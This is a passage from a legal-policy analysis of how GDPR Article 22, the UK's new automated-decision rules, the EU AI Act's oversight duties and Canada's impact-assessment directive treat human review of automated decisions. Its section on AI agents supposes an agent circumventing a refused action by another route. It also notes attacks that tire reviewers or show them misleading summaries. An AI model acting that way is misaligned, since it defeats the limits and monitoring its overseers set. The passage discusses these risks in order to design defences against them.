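In February 2025 the CJEU decided what an affected person can learn about such a score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

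This kind of explanation would suit the cleaner. A letter saying that her score would have been 41 instead of 87 with steady wages would show the model's fault to someone who knows no statistics, and give her an argument for an appeal. But the city could point to the caseworker and deny that it owed her the letter, so the right to an explanation still depends on how meaningful his involvement is.

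The Dutch courts have dealt with that problem more directly. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated. The ruling is closer to the caseworker's position than SCHUFA is, because it concerns the human decision itself rather than a score produced beforehand.

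The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber about €825 million for unlawful automated decision-making, following complaints from 171 French drivers (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed. It maintains that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Hennis, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, 2026). After the appeal court's ruling, a company can't assume that any human review would be sufficient.

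In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Under the new wording, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the same decision. This would make little difference to welfare agencies, which depend on the exception for decisions authorised by law. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it did not solve the problem of nominal reviewers.

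### What British law now permits

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to decisions made before that date. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

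| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibition with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards |
| Special category data | Strict limits | Strict limits remain |
| Solely automated means | Not defined further | No "meaningful human involvement" |
| Affected person's rights | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, challenge | The same, plus information about the decision |

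Under the old rules, a British council that wanted software to suspend an allowance by itself generally needed a law that authorised the automated decision. The council now needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data and must provide the safeguards. The stricter limits still apply if the model uses health data, as a model for disability benefits probably would.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to remove the whole clause from the bill. He objected that decisions based on postcode, nationality or sex would have weaker protection than those based on sensitive data (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Dutch risk model, which included nationality as an indicator, illustrates his concern. Equality law still prohibits such discrimination in Britain, but the affected person has to discover it before they can challenge it.

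The Act gives little guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful. Article 22A requires anyone assessing it to consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which resembles the CJEU's concern with how strongly a lender draws on a score. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it, because it came after Brexit. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules* explains that ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could use this power either to rule out or to accept token checks.

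Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London councils, describes two functions of human review under these rules. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the things an organisation must provide to comply. If the caseworker has a meaningful part before the suspension, the special safeguards do not apply; otherwise, the cleaner can ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. That second check could be as meaningless as the first if the official carrying it out sees only the score.

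### The regulator's evidence

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on new guidance from 31 March to 29 May 2026. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that token human oversight is not sufficient under the guidance. Under the ICO's more specific audit checklist, *Human review*, organisations should log each override with the reasons, employ qualified reviewers with a manageable caseload, and report test results to senior managers. These steps would help the overloaded caseworker in the example and produce evidence that a regulator can inspect, although a low number of overrides could mean either that the caseworker is careless or that the model is good.

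The ICO also spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" without meaningful human involvement (quoted by Keystone Law). Many of them had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is, and the ICO's wording is cautious, but the finding suggests that an organisation's own description of its process is poor evidence of who decides. Some may misdescribe it unintentionally because they think of a rejected applicant as someone the recruiter never got round to, rather than someone a computer turned down.

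The courts have had few chances to settle the matter. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) reports very few legal challenges to automated decisions in the UK over the previous ten years, despite widespread automation in government. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to sue.

### The Joint Committee's report

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), based on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. It found that gaps in existing law can leave people harmed by AI without a remedy. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. It wants clearer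 law and stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions.

That conclusion agrees with what the ICO already tells organisations, so putting it into statute would mainly make it harder to ignore. The committee's other recommendations could change more. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations among the committee's 59 findings. High-risk systems would need prior approval, and those who deploy systems with significant effects would have to disclose their use and explain the purpose. The committee also wants a single regulator that can impose sanctions, and due diligence by developers as well as deployers.

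The disclosure duty seems the most useful of these for the cleaner. It would depend on the effect a system can have, so the city would have to tell her about the model whether or not a caseworker was involved. The duty alone would not entitle her to the reasons for her own score.

The government had until 14 November to respond, but had not done so when the campaign organisation Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) appeared online on 1 December. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had written to another parliamentary committee on 23 September, but his letter (Narayan, 2026) commits the government only to keep considering possible interventions.

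### A duty to inquire into the machine

English public law offers another way to challenge a decision that an official took with AI advice, which comes from a 1970s dispute about schools. Newly elected councillors in Tameside, in Greater Manchester, dropped an approved plan to replace grammar schools with comprehensives. They then had to select pupils before the start of the school year, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered the council's conduct unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

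The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister in *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside*, reported in 1977. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

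Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty covers AI advice. If a recommendation materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns in *AI in local decision making* that a council that cannot explain the origin or quality of important inputs may struggle to defend its decision.

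In the benefits office, the city would have to know whether anyone had tested the model on claimants with irregular wages. The caseworker could not find this out in six minutes, but the Tameside duty rests on the authority, which can find out once for all its files. The argument also applies to decisions that the UK's new safeguards leave out because they had meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. The Tameside duty applies to any official who decides, so an authority cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer.

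However, later cases have set a low standard for authorities to meet. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that deciding what to look into is mainly up to the authority. A judge will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with its inquiries. *Balajigari*, a 2019 immigration case, helps claimants somewhat, because the Court of Appeal held that good information matters more when an authority has wide discretion.

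The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI, and suggests closer review where a system threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because an official who relies heavily on a system may need information about its reliability to make a rational decision. Their disagreement would matter if, for example, the supplier had told the city that its model was 90% accurate overall but had given no figures for people with irregular wages. Under the present standard, a judge could find that a reasonable council might have been satisfied with that, whereas a judge following Craig's approach would be more likely to ask for the missing figures. Craig's view seems better suited to cases of discrimination, which an overall accuracy figure can easily hide.

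Even a successful claim may not get the cleaner her money. The court will usually send the decision back to the city, which can make it again with better information. She must also bring the case within three months, and she needs to know there was a score. Judicial review is more useful for forcing an authority to examine a system than for correcting thousands of individual decisions.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

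Article 22 and the British rules share a weakness. An organisation that can avoid legal duties by involving a human has a reason to do so as cheaply as possible. The size of that incentive depends on the alternatives. In an example with invented figures, the city suspends 10,000 allowances a year and can organise the work in three ways.

| Arrangement | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
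| Nominal review | Six minutes per file | 1,000 |
| Full automation with safeguards | One claimant in ten objects, and each objection takes two hours | 2,000 |
| Real review | 45 minutes per file | 7,500 |

Suppose that no law authorises full automation. Under the EU rule, the city must choose between real and nominal review, and nominal review saves it 6,500 hours if nobody detects it. Under the British rules, the city can automate openly, so pretending that a human decides saves only 1,000 hours. The more permissive law reduces the incentive to pretend because it lets the city suspend everyone's allowance without a human looking first. This is worse for claimants who do not object, including those who never see the letter, as happened to many Australians under Robodebt.

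Courts and regulators can reduce the incentive by refusing to count nominal review as human involvement, as the Amsterdam court did. But this requires them to examine an organisation's internal practices, and the drivers' cases took years. Putting the burden of proof on the organisation would help. A city that wanted its suspensions treated as human decisions would have to produce its override log, its caseloads and the results of a test with planted errors. If it could not, the decisions would legally count as automated.

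A more thorough remedy would require notice, reasons and a right of challenge for every significant decision that a system materially influences, whether or not a human takes part. The committee's disclosure proposal and the Tameside argument both point in this direction. One objection is that almost every official now uses software, so the duties could cover a caseworker who adds up wages in a spreadsheet. Lawmakers would therefore need to set a threshold for material influence, and organisations would argue about where it lies. But organisations could not fall below it just by hiring someone to press "confirm". They would have to give reviewers enough time and information to reach decisions that depend less on the score.

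## The human oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bases its duties on a system's intended use. If that use is high-risk, the developer and the deployer have duties even when a person checks every output. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR and the new British rules apply their special safeguards to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's human oversight duties to December 2027 at the earliest.

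### Which public uses are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers most high-stakes public decisions. Its list includes decisions on essential benefits, the ranking of emergency calls, and various uses in policing, asylum, visas and border control. Statewatch's *Annex I* sets out the police uses, which include assessing a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, evaluating evidence, and profiling people during investigations. A burglary map that ranks streets does not clearly fit any of these uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not cover a European army's equivalent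 of Maven.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a case much like the city's housing allowance model. Software flags benefit claims for possible fraud, and a case handler then decides whether fraud occurred. The Commission considers this high-risk because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 allow no exemption for systems with a human in the loop, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) points out. A city therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a nominal reviewer.

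An organisation might avoid the Act's oversight duties by using simpler software. The Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that this excludes some automated decision-making. Robodebt's income averaging was a fixed calculation and would probably fall outside the Act, despite the harm it did.

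A system on the Annex III list can also be exempt from the duties if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that summarises medical reports, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Here, human review does affect whether the duties apply, and the exemption gives developers a reason to describe their tools as preparatory. But a bad summary can mislead, as Copilot's nearly did in *Fault Lines*.

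### Article 14, clause by clause

Suppose an asylum office buys software that reads applications and interview transcripts, marks contradictions, and recommends either the ordinary procedure or an accelerated one with shorter deadlines. An Afghan applicant says he was arrested in the winter of 1399, a year in the Afghan calendar that ran from March 2020 to March 2021. One interpreter writes 2020 and the next writes 2021. The software marks this as a contradiction and recommends the accelerated procedure.

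The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page classifies tools that assess the plausibility of an applicant's account as high-risk. A tool that only highlighted word-for-word differences between two statements would be exempt, but these tools assess what the differences mean.

Article 14 mainly binds the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the developer could reasonably foresee. Such misuse would include an official copying the software's "contradiction" into a refusal letter without checking it.

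Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build it in where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software could block a recommendation until the official has opened both transcripts, or the developer could instruct the office to have a second official check every tenth file. The second measure requires a good deal of work from the office and almost none from the developer, but Article 14 does not rank one kind of measure above the other.

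The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults. The official needs to know that the software compares dates without recognising calendars, which she can learn only if the developer tested for it and disclosed the result.
- Remain aware of automation bias. A developer could arguably comply by putting a warning on the screen, but a warning did not stop the professionals in the Commission's experiment from following a discriminatory system.
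- Interpret the output correctly. "Contradiction: high" could mean that the two dates certainly differ or that the applicant is probably lying. Only the first is true here.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The official can then choose the ordinary procedure for the Afghan applicant.
- Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a "safe state". A robot arm can freeze, but asylum files cannot wait indefinitely. The safe state for this software would presumably be to send every new file to the ordinary procedure.

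Article 14 mainly supports two of the four conditions for an effective reviewer, causal power and epistemic access. It covers only a small part of self-control, awareness of automation bias, and doesn't address the reviewer's intentions. It sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. The software with the on-screen warning would pass a checklist, but it might fail an experiment in which officials had to spot planted calendar errors.

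### Two people for a biometric match

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. If two reviewers each accept one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will both accept only one in a hundred. But they will often look at the same blurred photograph, so the benefit is probably smaller.

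The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to arrest or detention. Border guards would need to call a colleague only for travellers whom the system matched, so lack of time would be a weak argument for the exemption unless matches are very frequent or urgent.

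Police who search recorded footage for a suspect need authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from another authority whose decisions courts can review, unless the search is for the first identification of a potential suspect. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the match, which again raises the problem of a human reviewer whose role is only nominal.

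### The developer's share and the public body's share

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the asylum office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and "support". Support could include enough time for each file, but the article sets no caseload and leaves the office free to organise its own resources.

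| Matter | Developer | Asylum office |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | Tests the software on mixed calendars and reports the result | Trains officials to check dates |
| Data | Explains which transcripts the software can handle | Makes sure that the transcripts it supplies are suitable |
| Override | Provides a way to reject a recommendation | Gives officials the authority and time to use it |
| Faults | Investigates reports and corrects the software | Monitors the software, and reports and suspends it if it presents a risk |
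| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| Affected person | Supplies information about the system | Tells applicants that it uses the system |

The last duty covers systems that only assist a human decision, so it resembles the disclosure rule that the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended. Article 86 separately gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because an asylum appeal can take longer. The Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, so the office should keep the logs at least until an applicant can no longer appeal.

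In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise how the Act divides oversight between developer and deployer, and find that it lacks provisions on organisational oversight and on how long oversight should last. In the example, the developer could say that its manual mentioned the calendar problem, and the office could reply that the software should have recognised the calendar. The criticism about organisational oversight is slightly overstated, since the office as an institution has the duty to monitor and suspend a system. But the office has to act only when it has reason to think there is a risk, and an office that keeps no record of overrides may never notice the risk.

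### Consultation as an option

The asylum office must assess the software's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists the required contents, including how and how often the office will use the system, which groups the system may harm, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The office reports the result to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. In similar cases, the office may rely on the developer's existing assessment, but it could then miss whatever the developer overlooked.

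Article 27 does not require the office to consult anyone. In the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 96* only suggests that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate. A recital can help a court interpret the law but does not create a duty. The Council of Europe guidelines of 2019 address developers on consultation, whereas Recital 96 addresses deployers, who usually become involved after the developer has designed the system. Experts could still advise the office not to buy the software, but they would have less chance to change how it works.

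The Act has its own expert bodies. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists an advisory forum and a scientific panel among the institutions the EU had to set up by August 2025. The forum advises the Commission and the European AI Board, where the member states sit, and the panel helps authorities enforce the Act, especially for general-purpose models. Neither is responsible for advising a developer on a product or an asylum office on its triage.

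The Commission's original proposal of 2021 contained no fundamental rights impact assessment. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add one, with a duty to consult. Deployers other than small and medium-sized companies would have had to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, including bodies such as equality and data protection authorities, and give them six weeks to respond. The compromise with the member states in December 2023 kept the assessment but dropped the duty to consult. The negotiators met in private, so the public record does not fully explain why.

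A duty to consult would matter most for organisations that do not expect to like the answers, since those that value criticism may consult anyway. A refugee organisation could have told the office about the calendar problem in an afternoon. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) pays particular attention to vulnerable people and overlapping forms of disadvantage, which officials are unlikely to understand fully from their own files.

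However, consultation takes time and money, may repeat work already done for a data protection assessment, and can become a formality. An office could send a long document to ten charities during the August holidays and treat their silence as agreement. Police may also be unable to share some details. These objections are reasonable for a village council with a dozen cases a year, but much weaker for a national asylum office that spends months on procurement. Parliament's proposed six-week consultation period could have applied only to systems that affect many people.

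A member state can still introduce a duty. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum, so national authorities may demand stricter scrutiny from public bodies before they use a system. Developers' obligations are fully harmonised, which leaves countries less room to add to them. A government that wanted to make expert committees compulsory would therefore find it easier to start with its own agencies than with the companies the 2019 guidelines addressed.

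### The delay to December 2027

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. It is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
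| Older parts of certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 |

The third row could matter most for people who deal with welfare or asylum offices. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* confirms that the amendment kept the 2030 date. An older system comes under the Act sooner if its design changes significantly. A city therefore has a reason to delay a major redesign of its fraud model, even one that would make the model fairer.

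The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) press release reports that members approved the delay on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and gives legal certainty as the reason. Developers were still waiting for technical standards. A developer that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

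In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendment largely cosmetic, because it gives companies more time without solving the underlying problem. She has a point where duties are vague, since a developer cannot easily tell how much money to spend on "effective" oversight without a defined test. Waiting sixteen months will not help unless the standards contain one.

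Campaign groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider omnibus package as a rollback of rights. Data protection and equality law still apply in the meantime, but they also applied to the Dutch childcare benefit model and did not stop it in time.

The missing standards are a better reason to delay developers' duties than those of public bodies. An asylum office needs the developer's instructions for some of its duties, but even without a European standard it can tell applicants about the software, train its staff and consider who might be harmed. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed the technical ones.

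### AI agents and approval of every step

Article 14 fits the triage software fairly well because the software gives the official one recommendation to accept or reject. An AI agent might handle the whole file, requesting documents, translating them, looking up conditions in Afghanistan, choosing a procedure and writing to the applicant. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse its actions, which is difficult with agents. The European Commission, in *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, describes its own thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

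The most obvious solution is for an official to approve each step. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this would satisfy the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose, and a little arithmetic supports that view. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps per file and handles 200 files a day. At ten seconds per approval, officials would spend about 22 hours a day on 8,000 approvals. If each step has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the share of files with at least one error is:

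1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 18%

An official who approves each step separately sees one error in 200 steps, so she will soon get used to clicking "yes". If she checks completed files before they take effect, the same staff time allows almost seven minutes per file, and nearly one file in five contains an error. However, she has to find the error among 40 steps, and she cannot undo a letter that the agent has already sent.

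A better arrangement would focus human attention on steps that are hard to reverse. If three steps per file fall into this group, the same 22 hours allow more than two minutes for each. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, finds that they consider whether an action can be rolled back when deciding what to permit. It also suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. Programmers can often restore an earlier version of a file, but an asylum office cannot take back information its agent has sent to an applicant's home government.

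| Method | Use in the asylum office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | An official confirms all 40 steps | Thousands of approvals with few errors among them |
| Limits | The agent cannot contact foreign governments | It may reach the same result in another way |
| Monitoring | Alerts tell officials about unusual sequences of steps | Harm can occur before anyone reacts |
| Reversal | An official moves a file back to the ordinary procedure | Some effects are permanent |

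Limits seem the best protection against irreversible harm, because they do not depend on anyone's attention. But an agent that is refused one action may try another way to get the same result. If the office denies it access to the applicant's phone, it might search his public posts for the same information. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that users be able to rule out whole approaches to a task as well as single actions.

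*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that language models learn from text containing many examples of people and organisations evading oversight. To monitor the agent, the office should therefore record its actions with separate software, and not rely only on the agent's account of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also mentions attacks that tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Its alternatives to approving every action include reviewing the agent's plan beforehand, flagging irreversible steps and redirecting the agent partway through.

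The office has to find out whether reviewers actually check the steps that still need their approval. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends giving them wrong proposals that look harmless, and blocking these before they have any effect. If reviewers approve everything, the agent is more independent in practice than the organisation acknowledges in its policy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests remedies such as deliberate pauses and jobs that do not reward approval by default.

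These measures are compatible with Article 14, which requires oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy and does not require a human to approve each step. But there is no agreed way to show that a particular combination of measures is enough. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* calls for the technical standards to address agents explicitly, ideally before the duties begin. Until the standards do so, an asylum office that buys an agent will have to decide for itself which steps a human must approve, and a court may later disagree.

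## Canada's directive on automated decisions

Canada's federal government requires consultation with outside experts for many of its own systems, whereas the EU's AI Act lets public bodies decide whether to consult them. The same Canadian rules determine when a human must make the final decision. The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees the federal administration, launched the rules on 4 March 2019, less than six weeks after the Council of Europe's committee adopted its non-binding guidelines. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, new systems had to comply from 1 April 2020.

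The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" when a federal department makes an administrative decision about a person or business. This includes fixed calculations like Robodebt's income averaging, which the AI Act probably does not cover. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive's duties apply even when an officer makes the final decision.

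### How the questionnaire produces a level

Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Officials fill it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final results.

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists the questions. Officials explain why they want to automate and whether they considered not automating. They state whether the system will make the decision or assist an officer. They also rate how much the decision could affect people's rights, dignity, health and finances, and how easily someone could reverse it. Other questions cover bias in the training data, proxies for protected characteristics, and whether officials consulted the people most affected.

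Each answer carries points. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives these maximums, as of May 2026:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other measures to reduce risk | 37 | 67 |
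| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score. The score after any deduction, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the level: Level I is up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above 75%.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, assessed a tool in 2023 that sorts work permit applications from people already in the country. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) show a raw score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35. On the current scale, the calculation runs as follows:

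1. The mitigation score is 35 out of 77, or 45%. This is below 80%, so there is no deduction.
2. The score stays at 52, which is 31% of 169.
3. A score of 31% means Level II.

IRCC used an earlier questionnaire with a different scale, but its result was also Level II. Scores from different versions are not comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that prioritises employment insurance claims for recalculation show a score of 27 and Level II. Another federal assessment, of a tool for similar work, shows a score of 30 but only Level I, so the department needed neither a peer review nor a notice to claimants. The higher score can lead to the lower level only because the maximum possible score was different.

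The deduction can remove the requirement that a human take the final decision. A system with a raw score of 95, or 56%, is at Level III. With 61 mitigation points, a human must still decide, but with 62 the score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the software may decide alone. Many of the mitigation questions concern audit trails, data quality and privacy. A good audit trail is a poor reason to remove a person who might prevent a wrongful refusal, because it only helps someone reconstruct the refusal later.

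The weights are also debatable. A system with the maximum points for impact and type of decision has 60 of 169 points, or 36%, and needs about 25 more from other areas to rise above Level II. In practice, it would probably get some of these for using personal data. More strangely, officials who do not know an answer are told to choose the option with the fewest points, so ignorance lowers the score on risk questions. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that such scores can create new risks when people make errors or misread them.

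### What each level requires

The April 2023 version of the directive set the following requirements.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate, usually short-term | High, can be difficult to reverse | Very high, often irreversible |
| Human involvement | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | Human takes the final decision | Human takes the final decision |
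| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with each refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Recourse | Information on any way to challenge the decision | Same | Same | Same |
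| Approval | No special approval | No special approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The important threshold for human control is between Levels II and III. From Level III up, the process must include specific points at which a human can intervene. At Levels I and II, software may refuse someone a benefit without any human involvement, as long as the department explains the refusal and tells them how to challenge it.

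Training requirements also rose with the system's level. At Level II, the directive required only documentation on how the system works. Courses became compulsory at Level III, and at Level IV the department had to repeat them and verify that staff had completed them. An officer who reviews the output of a Level II system may therefore have had no training in when to doubt it.

### Peer review

A department must obtain a peer review before it launches a system at Level II or above. Under the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department chooses reviewers from other government bodies, universities, civil society organisations or outside contractors, or asks an advisory board designated by the Secretariat. Reviewers should have at least five years of relevant work experience, although the department may accept education in place of part of it. They also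 need security clearance and must disclose conflicts of interest, including payment for the review.

The department should look for both technical and ethical expertise. Human rights expertise is optional, and the guide mentions it only as an example of relevant experience. A statistician and a privacy specialist could therefore review a system that decides on benefits even if neither knows human rights law. The review is compulsory, unlike the committees in the Council of Europe guidelines, but it does not have to be based on human rights.

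A review should take place once the assessment and the privacy checks are complete or well under way. The guide suggests allowing one to three months, and timing the review so that reviewers can examine the actual system while the department can still fix problems. By then the department has usually committed to automation.

The reviewers first check the department's answers to the questionnaire and confirm the level. If they find a discrepancy, they should not continue until the department has dealt with it. This check may be their most useful function, because the department scores its own system and has something to gain from a low result. If the reviewers find that a system scored too low belongs at Level III, a human must make the decision.

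Before launch, the department must publish the full review or a plain-language summary. It also prepares a response that lists the changes it will make or explains why it rejects a recommendation. The senior official in charge of the programme considers both documents. The department does not have to follow the advice, and the guide only encourages it to publish its response.

On the six questions for any expert committee, peer review does fairly well on access, because reviewers may see bias tests, source code and, where possible, the model itself. It also provides for publication and a reply. It does worse on timing, and on appointment, because the department selects its own reviewers and may pay them. Reviewers have no veto, but a missing review should delay a launch.

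In 2023 the data science team at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed an Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) model for International Experience Canada, which issues temporary work permits. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* reports that the team worked from documents and had no significant concerns. The team recommended that IRCC state who would audit the model and explain how it would prevent automation bias, because officers who knew that the model had approved a file might check the rest of it less strictly.

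IRCC accepted both points. It arranged for staff to assess a random sample of applications in full twice a week, and it kept the model's sorting rules out of the officers' manual. Leaving the rules out has the same drawback as at the Dutch benefits agency, because officers who do not know the rules are less likely to notice a bad one.

The team also concluded that IRCC had thoroughly vetted the model from a legal and ethical perspective, but this is difficult for data scientists to confirm from documents. The public had little chance to object before IRCC launched the model on 7 November 2023, which the Open Government Portal lists as the release date of the assessment record.

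### Automatic approval of routine immigration cases

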